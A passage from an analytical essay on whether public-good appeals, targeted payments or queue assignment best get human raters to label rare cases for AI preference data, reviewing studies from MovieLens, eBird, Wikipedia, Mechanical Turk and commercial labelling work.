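| Told their score was below average | 0.4 → 0.7 | 4.3 → 9.0 | 9% → 8% |
| Told their score was about average | 0.5 → 4.7 | 5.3 → 21.8 | 9% → 22% |
| Told their score was above average | 1.8 → 2.1 | 18.1 → 13.9 | 10% → 15% |

Chen and colleagues compared how each of three groups of members changed after the newsletter with how the control group changed, and found no significant difference for rare films. After the newsletter, members with above-average scores did rate significantly more rare films than those with below-average scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people who learn they are doing well turn to helping others. But the above-average members had also rated more rare films before the newsletter, and both groups increased by the same 0.3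 films.

The same goes for another helpful task, correcting entries in the film database. According to the abstract, above-average members "mainly engage in activities that help others", and they did supply 94% of the net-benefit group's corrections. But they averaged 1.5 corrections each, while members of the control group, who had no scores to compare, averaged 2.0.

The control group's results are more encouraging for the public-good view. Its rare share nearly tripled, and it rated more rare films even though it rated fewer films overall. Its newsletter contained no comparison, but it had a link labelled "rate rare movies" and a note that doing so "will help others get more movie recommendations". Every group got this link and note, so the trial had no group without the appeal, and the rise could have another cause. In a group of 134, the increase of 1.1 films per member comes to about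 147 ratings, which one keen member could have supplied alone. A few people also seem to account for the jump in the about-average group, since a test based on ranks, which a few very large values hardly affect, found nothing unusual there.

### Altruism scores

If people rate rare films in order to help, the more altruistic members should rate more of them. After the experiment, members said how far they agreed with statements such as that they were "helpful and unselfish with others", and the researchers turned the answers into an altruism score. Among members with above-average net benefit, those with low altruism scores had rated 0.7 rare films in the month, those with middling scores 2.0 and those with high scores 5.8. Ratings of popular films fell from 16.3 to 11.0 to 8.3 across the same groups. The groups' total ratings were not far apart, but the share that went to rare films rose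 from 4% to 41%.

This result fits the public-good view better than any other on MovieLens, but it rests on very few people. A high altruism score meant more than one standard deviation above the mean, which usually describes about a sixth of a group. If the above-average members were a third of the 130 people in the net-benefit group, about half a dozen of them scored that high, and together they rated some 40 rare films. In a regression on the whole net-benefit group, high altruism was associated with significantly more rare ratings among active members, but not among all members. The survey also came after the month of rating, so members who had just helped others find obscure films might have been more willing to call themselves helpful.

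### Showing what each rating is worth

In the newsletter experiment, members learned that rare films in general needed ratings. Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006), in *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution*, put a value on each film. They gave 160 MovieLens members a list of the 150 films each was most likely to be able to rate, with between half a smiley face and three next to each title. Members were split into groups of 32, and the meaning of the smileys depended on the group. The table gives the chance that a member rated a given film on the list, and what that implies for all 150.

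| What the smileys stood for | Chance of rating a film | Films rated out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to fans of film genres the member likes | 15.8% | 24 |
| Value to all MovieLens users | 10.2% | 15 |
| Likelihood that the member had seen the film (control) | 7.4% | 11 |
| Value to the member | 7.2% | 11 |
| Value to fans of film genres the member dislikes | 5.9% | 9 |

Members rated more films when the smileys stood for a benefit to everyone than when they stood for a benefit to themselves. This supports public-good framing, at least for the volume of ratings. Members were also more likely to rate a film the more smileys it had, and the number of smileys made the most difference when the beneficiaries shared the member's taste. So people can respond to the size of a benefit when they can see it. The public-good view depends on this, and DellaVigna and Pope's effort experiment gave reason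 to doubt it.

However, the smileys showed how much the researchers predicted one more rating of a film would improve everybody's recommendations, not how rare the film was. The number of ratings a film already had was one input among several, and the researchers do not report whether films with many smileys had few ratings. The list would also have left out most very obscure films, because it held only films the member had probably seen. With 32 people in a group, a few keen members could noticeably shift its average.

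The last row of the table shows that members did least for people whose taste they didn't share, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such appeals for rare cases. Rashid and colleagues point out that the reason may not be a lack of sympathy, since these smileys may have drawn attention to films on which the member had no opinion. But if members did lack sympathy, that would matter for preference labels, because an unusual prompt often comes from someone unlike the typical rater. An appeal to help speakers of a small language might work well on other speakers of that language and poorly on everyone else.

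Wording can also reduce contributions. In a 2005 experiment led by Kimberly Ling, researchers emailed MovieLens members about their contributions. Members who read an explanation of what their ratings were worth, to themselves or to others, contributed less than members whose email left it out. Rashid and colleagues, who followed up on that experiment, suspect that people resisted an obvious attempt to persuade them, so they moved the information into the page itself.

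Telling people that they had something unusual to offer worked better. In related email experiments from 2004, which Chen and colleagues summarise, members contributed more when the researchers reminded them of their uniqueness. A rater who alone can judge a rare prompt is in a similar position. The result isn't clear evidence of concern for others, since members may have contributed more simply because they enjoyed hearing that they were special.

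### Telling economists how many people will read

*Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test of the appeal to social benefit, a field experiment on Wikipedia. In 2016, the researchers emailed 3,974 academic economists and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles in their field. Every email described Wikipedia as one of the public's main sources of information and said that an article averaged 426 views a month. Half of the emails added that the researchers would pick only articles with more than 1,000 views, so that the comments would benefit many readers. Some emails also said that the articles might cite the economist's own work, and some of those promised a public acknowledgement.

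The promise of more readers had no detectable effect. Among economists whose emails didn't mention citations, it raised the share who agreed to help by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3, so the true effect could be as large as about six points in either direction. Mentioning citations raised agreement by about six points in the emails that also promised many readers.

About 1,600 economists agreed to help, but only 512 commented on at least one article. The journal version, Chen, Farzan and colleagues' *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2024), reports that none of the messages significantly changed actual contributions. Comments were longer and better when the article closely matched the economist's research. The researchers described the citation message as a private benefit in the 2020 version, but as a signal that the article matched the person's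 expertise in the 2024 version.

This is a weaker test of public-good framing than it seems, because all the economists read that they would be helping the public. As in the Biome trial, only an addition to the framing varied. The addition was also weak, because the emails mentioned 1,000 views a month, while the recommended articles averaged about 14,000.

Evidence from a real change in readership suggests the opposite. When the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia, editors abroad, who still had access, cut their contributions by 42.8%, according to a 2011 study that Chen and colleagues cite. Those editors had lost a large part of their audience, and perhaps some fellow editors too. People may respond to a drastic change in how many others they help but ignore a sentence about it in an email.

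An appeal to readership could also draw effort away from rare cases. An economist who wants to reach the most readers should improve the most popular article, not a neglected one. Similarly, public-good framing such as "your labels will help millions of users" could lead raters to favor common prompts, because it invites them to think about audience size, which is larger for those prompts. The sevenfold advantage of a rare label comes from how much each label improves the answers, which audience size doesn't measure.

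### Rarity as an attraction in itself

People may also seek out rare things because they like them. A birdwatcher who drives all night to see a lost Siberian thrush isn't necessarily thinking of science. If this taste explains why raters choose rare items, public-good framing has no effect on the choice, and a paid rater with the same taste would pick the same items.

Laney, Hallman and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery*, studied such trips using records from eBird, a website where birdwatchers submit a checklist for each outing. They looked at 273 occasions between 2008 and 2017 when someone in the continental United States reported a bird that birders do not record there every year. For each occasion, they counted the checklists from within nine kilometres in the two weeks before the first report, while the bird was there,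 and in the six weeks after the last sighting. The number of checklists rose well above its usual level once the news was out and then declined. It fell below that level after people stopped finding the bird, possibly because birders had tired of the place.

Nobody had asked these people to fill a gap in the data, and most of them didn't, because the first report had already established that the bird was there and later checklists mainly showed how long it stayed. Laney and colleagues tested birders' theory that a crowd around one rarity leads to the discovery of others, and found that the chance of finding another rarity was no better during these events than at other times. Latitude and the distance to a small airport affected the size of the crowd, but how rare the bird was made no detectable difference. The website encourages the chase by listing every species a user has seen and sending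 alerts about rare birds.

These records show where people went but not why. In *Decision-making of citizen scientists when recording species observations*, Bowler, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) asked about motives in a survey of 899 people in Germany who record wildlife in their spare time. More than half said that supporting conservation was very important to them. Rarity was the most common trigger for reporting a chance sighting, and more than half said it prompted them often or very often. On planned searches, though, most people reported most or all of the species they saw, and few reported only rare ones.

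Bowler and colleagues' survey found no link between people's motives and how they collected data. If concern for the public good led people to rare species, those who wanted to help conservation should have recorded differently from those who mainly wanted to have fun. The survey relied on what people remembered and were willing to say, and a link is hard to detect when most respondents rate the same motive highly. Even so, the result weighs against the public-good view, because a preference for rare species was widespread and didn't depend on wanting to help.

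It is uncertain how far this attraction to rarity extends to preference labeling. Birders can enjoy seeing a rare bird, boast about it and add it to their lists, whereas an unusual question about tax law is less exciting. If rarity attracts people mostly through beauty, competition and collecting, it may do little to motivate raters unless a project adds those things, as Biome does with its points. The public-good argument doesn't depend on these pleasures, so it may be a better way to motivate raters to label dull rare cases.

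### Separating the two explanations

Rare kinds of items are usually also the ones that most need labels, so it is hard to tell whether raters choose them to help or because they like rare things. The two explanations predict different choices when a rare kind of item already has plenty of labels, or when a common kind has hardly any. Suppose a project has 5,000 labels on poems in a rare dialect and 50 on spreadsheet formulas, which users ask about all the time. A rater who wants to help should choose the spreadsheets if the project shows these numbers, while one who likes rare things should choose the poems. On eBird, people crowded around birds that others had already reported, as collectors would.

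Public-good framing would have an effect of its own if it shifted labelling towards the spreadsheets among raters who all saw the same numbers. If raters shifted just as much after seeing the numbers without any appeal, the information would explain the change, and a project could give it to paid raters too. If raters kept choosing the poems whatever they read, they would be choosing them for their rarity.

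The MovieLens newsletter combined at least three things that such a comparison would have to separate. The note about helping others was framing. Naming rare films as the ones that needed ratings was information about where help was needed. The link took members to those films, which saved them some of the search. In the item-choice model, the note might raise a, the information lets people see b(i), and the link lowers c(i). Every group got all three, so even if the rise in the control group's rare share was real, it can't be attributed to any one of them.

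The smiley experiment comes closer to isolating the framing. Two groups of members had the same kind of display, but one saw value to all users and the other saw value to themselves. The first group rated about four more films out of 150. A taste for rarity can't easily explain that gap. But the researchers calculated the two values by different methods, so the smileys also appeared on different films. The difference shows that an appeal on behalf of others can bring in more ratings, but leaves open whether it directs them to the films with the fewest.

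## The case that well-aimed payment does as much

Even if people respond to the size of a benefit, a project may not need them to, because it can build the value of a rare label into the price. In the toy model, flat pay brings in easy items first only because it offers the same sum for every item. A rater with time for one more item picks the rare one over the easy one if the extra pay for it, r, is large enough:

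r > [c(rare) − c(easy)] − a·[b(rare) − b(easy)]

The rare item takes 6 more units of effort than the easy one. For a rater with a = 0.5, the rare item's extra social value offsets 4.5 of those units, so any bonus above 1.5 is enough. A rater who cares nothing for others, or who can't tell which labels help most, needs a bonus above 6. Concern for others therefore lowers the bonus needed for rare labels, but the project can get them with a larger bonus alone.

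### Pressing keys for money and for the Red Cross

DellaVigna and Pope's effort experiment shows how money compares with other motives when the task stays the same. In May 2015 they paid 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, a flat $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Each pair of presses earned a point. The workers were randomly split into 18 groups of about 550, and apart from reminders and running totals on the screen, only one paragraph of the instructions differed between groups. The table leaves out seven groups that tested delayed, uncertain or all-or-nothing payments. The paper does not report the costs, which are calculated from the average scores.

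| Incentive or message | Average points | Extra cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | 0 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | under 2 cents |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 20 cents |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 85 cents |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | $2.18 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 19 cents |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | $1.92 |
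| A surprise bonus of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 40 cents |
| News that many earlier participants had passed 2,000 points | 1,848 | 0 |
| A promise to show workers how they compared with others | about 1,750 | 0 |
| A request to try hard because the researchers were interested in the result | about 1,750 | 0 |

Paying a cent per 100 points raised effort by a third, and raising the rate tenfold added only another 7%. The three messages raised effort by 15% to 21% without extra pay. DellaVigna and Pope conclude that every rate of pay beat every message, but the lowest rate beat the best message by only 35 points. That difference could be chance, since only differences of more than about 85 points are statistically significant.

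The Red Cross groups matter most for rare cases. Workers scored almost the same whether the charity got 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. They could have worked harder, since those who earned 10 cents for themselves scored about 250 points more. DellaVigna and Pope estimate that workers treated the 1-cent donation as if it were worth between 0.12 and 0.20 cents to themselves. If this came from concern for how much the Red Cross received, then even at the lower figure a 10-cent donation would have been worth 1.2 cents to them. They should then have scored slightly above 2,029, the average for workers who earned 1 cent for themselves, but they scored 1,918.

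This suggests that people give for the satisfaction of having given at all, which economists call warm glow, rather than out of concern for the amount. If raters feel the same way about their labels, public-good framing would steer them toward easy items, just as flat pay does.

This may not carry over to the choice of items, because each worker saw only one donation rate and had nothing to compare it with. MovieLens members saw films with few smileys next to films with many, and they responded to the difference. A rater who picks from a list is more like them. Pressing keys is also pointless work, and none of the messages told workers that it would help the public. DellaVigna and Pope warn that the ranking of motives probably depends on the task and the people.

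### Sending birdwatchers to empty places

The case for payment depends on evidence that people go where rewards are higher. In *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, Xue, Davies and colleagues describe Avicaching, a game that eBird started in March 2015 in Tompkins and Cortland counties, New York. Most of the records that birdwatchers send to eBird come from places near towns. The organisers picked public sites with no eBird records, in kinds of land that birdwatchers had neglected, such as forest and farmland. Every checklist from one of these sites earned points towards a lottery with prizes such as binoculars.

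The organisers changed the points every week. To set them, Xue and colleagues built a statistical model of how participants had reacted in earlier weeks. It estimates what share of a person's usual visits to site v will move to site u:

share(v → u) = exp(s(u, v)) / Σ exp(s(u′, v))

The sum runs over all the sites, including v itself. The score s(u, v) depends on the points on offer at u, its distance from v, its landscape, its popularity and the number of species a visitor can expect there. In a made-up example with two sites, a birdwatcher's usual site scores 2 and an empty one scores 0. The model predicts that 12% of the visits will move to the empty site, or 27% if extra points raise its score to 1. A program searched for the set of points that would spread the predicted visits most evenly. When Xue and colleagues tested the model on visits they had held back, its error was 0.26, compared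 with 0.36 for assuming that people would repeat their old habits.

Between 15 June and 15 September 2015, 482 of the 2,522 checklists from the two counties (19%) came from Avicaching sites. Cortland, the neglected county, had 202 checklists in those months, compared with 87 in the same months of 2013 and 2014 combined. A measure of how unevenly people spread their visits was 0.017 in both 2013 and 2014 and fell to 0.013 in 2015.

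Xue and colleagues interpret the 19% as effort that moved from crowded places to empty ones, but some of it may have been extra birdwatching, and the game ran without a control group. The organisers had also chosen sites with no records, so the count there could only rise. The jump in Cortland is better evidence because the county already had some records, though eBird's general growth could explain part of it.

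Xue and colleagues used the 2015 records from Cortland to predict where four bird species live, with and without the records from the Avicaching sites. Including those records improved the predictions for all four species, a lot for the ovenbird and hardly at all for the house finch. But including them also increased the amount of data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of sites.

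This result could also support public-good framing. The points showed people where records were scarce, and Xue and colleagues write that birdwatchers valued the points as a mark of their contribution to science. A game that published the same list of sites without prizes might have done nearly as well. Avicaching shows that a project can steer volunteers with rewards that vary by location, but not how much of the effect came from the prizes and how much from the information.

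### Paying people to look

Avicaching rewarded people for visiting a place, whatever birds they saw there. In *Improving big citizen science data*, Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues (2019) argue that wildlife projects should generally reward people for looking, rather than for what they find. Many projects rank people by their number of records or species, which encourages them to chase rarities and game the system. A project can predict how much a visit will add to its data, even though it can't predict which species the visitor will see. The value of a visit depends on how far the site is from other visited sites, how often people go there and how long ago the last visit was. It drops after each visit and rises again until the next. Callaghan and colleagues propose a map that shows these values and a leaderboard that adds them up.

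A related eBird project has similar rules. According to eBird's *Sapsucker Woods Acoustic Monitoring Project (SWAMP)*, participants get one point and one entry in a prize draw for each complete checklist of 5 to 60 minutes at a listed site. The project still gives some weight to finding species, since it also ranks participants by how many they record.

A project collecting preference labels could pay raters more to work on prompts from a neglected source, such as a language, a profession or a group of users, whether or not a given prompt turns out to be rare. Suppose 10% of the prompts from a legal-advice site are rare cases, compared with 1% of prompts in general. At 20 cents a label, each rare label would cost $2 from the legal site and $20 from the general pool. The project could double the rate for the legal site and pay only $4 per rare label. Raters gain nothing by calling a prompt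 rare, so they have no reason to lie about it.

Callaghan and colleagues did not test their proposal in a trial. They also aim for even coverage of places and times, which can differ from coverage of rare species. A neglected field may contain only common birds, just as a neglected source of prompts may contain only ordinary questions.

### Double or nothing

Payment can also change which items people answer by making some answers a bad bet. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, worked out a rule for jobs in which workers may skip questions. The project mixes in G test questions, to which it already knows the answers, and chooses a threshold T. It wants workers to answer when their chance of being right is above T and to skip otherwise. The payment is

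minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (the product of the scores on the test questions)

Each test question is scored 1/T for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer, and the worker's payment is multiplied by each score. With three test questions, T = 1/2, a maximum of 80 cents and no minimum, a worker starts with 10 cents. Each right answer doubles that sum, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

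Suppose the test questions are multiple-choice and a worker is 90% sure of one answer, 70% sure of another and 40% sure of the third. Answering the first multiplies the expected payment by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and answering the second multiplies it by 1.4, bringing it to 25.2 cents. Answering the third would multiply it by 0.8, reducing it to 20.2 cents, so the worker should skip that one. In general, each answer multiplies the expected payment by the worker's confidence divided by T, so answering raises the expected payment exactly when the confidence is above T. Workers don't know which questions are tests, so they should treat every question this way.

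Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives workers these incentives and also pays only the minimum to someone who gets every attempted test question wrong. A simpler rule pays a fixed sum for each right answer and half that for each skip. It also gives the right incentives, but someone who guesses at random between two options would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing. In early experiments with more than 900 worker–task pairs on Mechanical Turk, double or nothing significantly reduced errors at the same cost or less.

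Unchanged, the rule could reduce the share of labels that go to rare items. Suppose a queue has 950 common items and 50 rare ones, and raters are sure enough to answer 90% of the common items but only 40% of the rare ones. The project gets 855 common labels and 20 rare ones, so rare items make up 5% of the queue but only 2.3% of the labels.

A project could correct this by giving rare items a lower threshold, since the argument about confidence applies to each question separately. For a choice between two answers, T has to be above 1/2, because a rater who picks the more likely answer is always at least 50% sure. With T = 0.8 for common items, a right answer multiplies the payment by 1.25. With T = 0.6 for rare items, it multiplies the payment by 1.67. Raters would in effect earn a bonus for rare items, but only when they answer correctly. The project would also have to accept less reliable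 labels on those items.

The rule also requires questions with one correct answer, a condition Shah and Zhou state. Some comparisons meet this condition, such as those where one answer contains a plain factual error. Many others depend on taste, and for those the rule would reward raters for guessing the taste of whoever wrote the answer key.

### A bonus where the AI is unsure

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, ran a randomised test of bonuses for particular items. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. An AI model suggested an answer to each, and participants could accept it or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. A third group earned the same 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked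 out the answer themselves on an image where the AI had low confidence. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

On images where people usually do better than the AI, accuracy was 50% with plain pay, 48% with the flat bonus and 57% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but a gain of that size normally wouldn't be significant with 60 people in each group. The gain was 0.25 standard deviations, which would normally give a t-statistic of about 1.4, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. Their tests gave more weight to people with more precise averages, and the researchers seem to have counted those weights as extra observations.

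The change in behaviour is much clearer. People with plain pay accepted the AI's answer about half the time, and people with the targeted bonus accepted it a fifth of the time. That difference is 1.3 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. But people with the bonus also accepted the AI's answer less often on images where the AI usually does better than they do, and they got through about two fewer images than the plain-pay group. A labelling project can therefore use a targeted bonus to redirect effort, but the evidence that it improves the labels is still weak.

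### Rare cases that nobody has listed

To pay a rarity bonus, the project has to recognise rare items in advance, but not perfectly. Suppose a program flags 90% of rare items and wrongly flags 5% of easy ones. In the earlier pool of 980 easy items and 20 rare ones, it flags 18 rare items and 49 easy ones. At 3.5 per flagged item, the project pays 234.5 and gets 18 rare labels, or about 13 per rare label. If it paid 3.5 for every item in the pool, each rare label would cost 175.

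However, the rare items the program misses may be the most unusual ones. A kind of case that nobody at the project has thought of gets no bonus. The bonus used by Holstein and colleagues has a similar gap, because it depends on the AI's confidence and pays nothing where the AI is confidently wrong. Public-good framing may have an advantage for such cases, at least if raters write their own prompts. A nurse who wants to help might contribute a question about a drug interaction that is missing from the project's list.

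The project could instead let raters say which cases are rare and pay a bonus for each claim, but the bonus would encourage false claims. Suppose the bonus is 50 cents, the project checks 10% of claims, and a rater caught in a false claim loses the $3 earned on that batch. A false claim then earns 45 cents on average (0.9 × 50) and costs 30 cents (0.1 × 300), so lying is profitable. If the project checks 15% of claims, the expected gain is 42.5 cents and the expected loss is 45 cents, so lying is no longer profitable. But each check takes an expert's time, and the penalty is a weaker deterrent for raters who have earned little. Paying for each object that raters mark in an image creates the same temptation to make false claims.

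The image experiment shows how readily people adapt to a bonus. Some participants chose to work out an answer themselves and then entered the same answer the AI had given. This happened 17% of the time with plain pay, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the flat one. Some of these matches were surely honest, but several participants wrote that they entered the AI's answer for the money.

Comparing raters' answers with one another might be cheaper than expert checks. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* describes a bonus scheme called the peer truth serum, which raised the accuracy of crowd workers' answers by up to 80% in experiments. The scheme addresses errors that many workers share, which a project can't remove by asking more workers. False claims of rarity would be such errors, because every rater has the same reason to make them. Simply paying two raters when they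 agree would fail, since two raters who both call everything rare always agree. It is uncertain whether the peer truth serum would work when the claim itself earns money.

### When the AI is usually right

Paying raters to label rare cases accurately becomes expensive when they can copy a good AI model. On many labelling platforms, a model fills in an answer, then a person checks it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who in 2025 named the problem the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable the AI, the more it costs to motivate people to check its work.

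Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a rater who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e). If the project pays R for each correct answer, the rater's expected pay is

R × (1 − p + p·q(e))

Effort affects only the last term, so the rater has little reason to make any when p is small. In the simplest case, q(e) = e and the effort costs the rater e²/2, so the rater's best choice is e = R·p. To get an effort of 0.5, the project has to pay 5 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

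More elaborate rules have the same problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues proved that for any such rule in which more right answers never reduce the pay, the payment needed to keep up a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. However, the lower bound they derive for complex rules grows much more slowly than the cost of simple ones. For raters who value each extra dollar equally, the bound only triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%, though there may be no rule that costs that little.

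Most of the AI's remaining errors may be in rare cases. Suppose rare cases make up 2% of the items, and the AI gets half of them wrong and everything else right, for an overall error rate of 1%. A rater who copies all of the AI's answers then earns 99% of what a perfect rater would, even though half of the rare cases are labeled wrong.

Yin and colleagues propose planting some tasks, called sentinel tasks, on which the AI's answer is wrong and the project knows the right one. A rater earns a bonus for each sentinel they get right. If a share ρ of all tasks are sentinels and the bonus is b, the rater in the simple example chooses effort e = ρ·b, however good the AI is. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5, and bonuses cost 0.25 per task on average. Paying for accuracy instead would cost about 50 per task if the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

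The project can make sentinels by inserting errors or by reusing real AI errors that people caught in the past. Reusing past errors suits rare cases. If the AI fails mostly on unusual prompts, most of the sentinels will be unusual prompts, and raters who want the bonus will have to check those carefully. But if raters notice the pattern, they may check only the unusual prompts and copy everything else. That would do little harm if the AI is reliable on common prompts, but it would miss errors on prompts that look ordinary.

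In simulations, Yin and colleagues' scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on a political survey and about 70% on a set of protein data. The simulated raters responded to the bonus exactly as the theory assumes, so the results can't show how real raters would behave. Sentinels also need a known right answer, as double or nothing does. For preference labels, that limits them to comparisons in which one output is clearly worse, and the effort they encourage may not extend to close comparisons.

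## The case that item assignment matters more than motive

A project that plants sentinel tasks already chooses some of what raters see, and it can choose every item. Biome users decide what to photograph, but many raters judge whatever comes next in a queue. If they work through the whole queue, rare cases make up the same share of their labels as of the queue, whether they work for money or to help the public. A project that wants more labels on rare cases should therefore put more rare cases in the queue instead of focusing on motives.

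This argument is hard to fault where raters can't choose their items, but many raters have some choice. They may be able to skip an item or quit, and some write their own prompts or can ignore requests for feedback.

### Assigned queues

casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian report on a worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's Gemini models. She compared answers under set guidelines and rated any violations. The prompts, written by users or generated by a computer, came to her ready-made, except that she occasionally had to try to stump the model.

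The buyer can control the mix of prompts that raters label. As Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a $500,000 contract. A buyer who finds too few medical prompts in one batch can ask for more in the next.

Much of this work pays by the hour instead of by the label. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers who earned a median of $15 an hour. Specialists earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that rate for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates in December 2026 for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, which range from $24 to $300 an hour depending on the platform.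 Mercor, a startup that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor.

Hourly pay weakens the claim that money draws raters to easy items, since an hourly worker loses no pay by labeling a slow one. But time targets can still discourage slow work. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater who can't avoid a slow, unusual item may rush it to meet the target.

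In these operations, pay affects which cases get labeled mainly through whom the company hires. If a comparison takes 15 minutes, a label costs $100 from an attorney paid $400 an hour and $3.75 from a worker paid $15 an hour. A company that pays the higher price has chosen what kind of case to have labeled before any rater sees an item.

### Skipping and quitting

GlobalLogic used to instruct raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority reports that new rules then barred them from skipping such prompts and required them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously skip.

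The effect of skipping on the rare share is simple to work out. Let s be the rare share of the queue, and suppose raters label a fraction k(rare) of the rare items they see and k(common) of the common ones. The rare share of the labels is then

s·k(rare) / [s·k(rare) + (1 − s)·k(common)]

| Rare share of the queue | Raters label everything | Raters skip half of the rare items | Raters skip half of the common items |
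|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 17.6% | 46.2% |

A project whose queue is 10% rare cases and whose raters avoid them ends up with a higher share of rare cases among its labels than a project whose queue is 2% rare cases and whose raters seek them out. Raters' preferences can double or halve that share, but the project can multiply it by 15 by changing the queue.

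A ban on skipping, like Google's, closes the gap without changing anyone's pay or motives, but it may fill the gap with poor labels. Suppose a cardiologist picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and a layperson 55%. Even if laypeople made their mistakes independently, it would take a majority vote among more than 100 of them to match one cardiologist. A better rule would return each skipped item to the queue until it reaches a rater who can judge it. If 40% of raters can, the average item needs 2.5 offers, and the labeled items have the same mix of cases as the queue.

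Quitting is a bigger problem for the assignment view. Suppose raters label every common item but have a 50% chance of quitting for good each time they meet a rare one. If 2% of the queue is rare, the average rater gives 99 labels before quitting, one of them on a rare case. If the project raises that share to 20%, the average rater gives only nine labels, still with one on a rare case. The rare share of labels rises from 1% to 11%, but the project gets no more rare labels per rater and far fewer common ones. A stronger wish to stay would help. If the chance of quitting at a rare item fell to 25%, each rater would label three rare items on average, whatever their share of the queue.

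Assignment determines the share of labels that go to rare cases, but where raters can quit, the number of rare labels depends on their willingness to stay. Paid raters lose income if they quit, which many can't easily afford. A project that relies on volunteers has to take motive into account, because they can quit without losing income.

### Prompts that raters write

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe a project whose raters chose their own subjects. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at £9 an hour. After a survey, the participants talked to language models and scored the answers. Up to four models replied to each opening prompt. Participants had to hold two conversations on anything they liked, two on something that was important to them or represented their values, and two on something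 controversial in their community.

These instructions strongly affected what people wrote about. The researchers used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, and every topic except climate change was significantly related to the type of conversation. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more when people had to be controversial, while recipes and travel came up more when they had a free choice. Participants did all three types for the same hourly pay, so differences in pay can't explain the differences in topic.

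A project can therefore assign subjects even to people who write their own prompts. PRISM also partly supports the case for framing, because a sentence or two was enough to change the mix of subjects. But those sentences named the kind of subject the researchers wanted, which a general appeal to help the public doesn't do.

The project still had only loose control over what participants discussed. Free-choice conversations made up 39% of the total instead of the intended third, which the researchers attribute to technical difficulties, misunderstandings and people losing count. Also, 30% of the opening prompts fit none of the 22 topics. Some of those may be rare cases that no project would have thought to request, but sorting software also leaves out ordinary prompts that fall between topics.

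Visitors to Arena get no such instructions. The home page invites people to join "the community shaping the public leaderboard". In 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. (The Next Web reported only "more than 10 million" votes.) By Arena's figures, no more than about 12% of conversations led to a vote. Visitors can therefore affect the mix of labeled prompts in two ways, by choosing a prompt and by choosing whether to vote on the answers. If people voted half as often on rare prompts as on common ones, the rare prompts' share of votes would fall by about half, as it does with skipping.

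The prompts people submit to LMArena depend on what they use chatbots for. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, 26% of prompts involved coding and 7% mathematics. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. Arena can't make anyone ask about cardiology, but its size partly compensates, because a kind of prompt that attracts only one vote in a thousand would still have 82,000 votes.

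A change in how prompts are classified can look like a change in what people ask. In the same data, the share of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions appeared to drop sharply, but LMArena attributes most of the drop to a new classifier. In a small test, the old classifier tagged 89% of the true cases, but only 57% of the prompts it tagged were true cases. The new classifier tagged 70% of the true cases, and 89% of the prompts it tagged were true cases. With those error rates, the tagged share would halve even if visitors asked the same questions as before.

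### Requests inside a product

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user wrote the prompt to get an answer, so a thank-you message or a small reward for feedback is unlikely to change what they ask, though it may change whether they choose between the answers. The company decides which conversations include this request, and it can ask more often when a prompt looks unusual.

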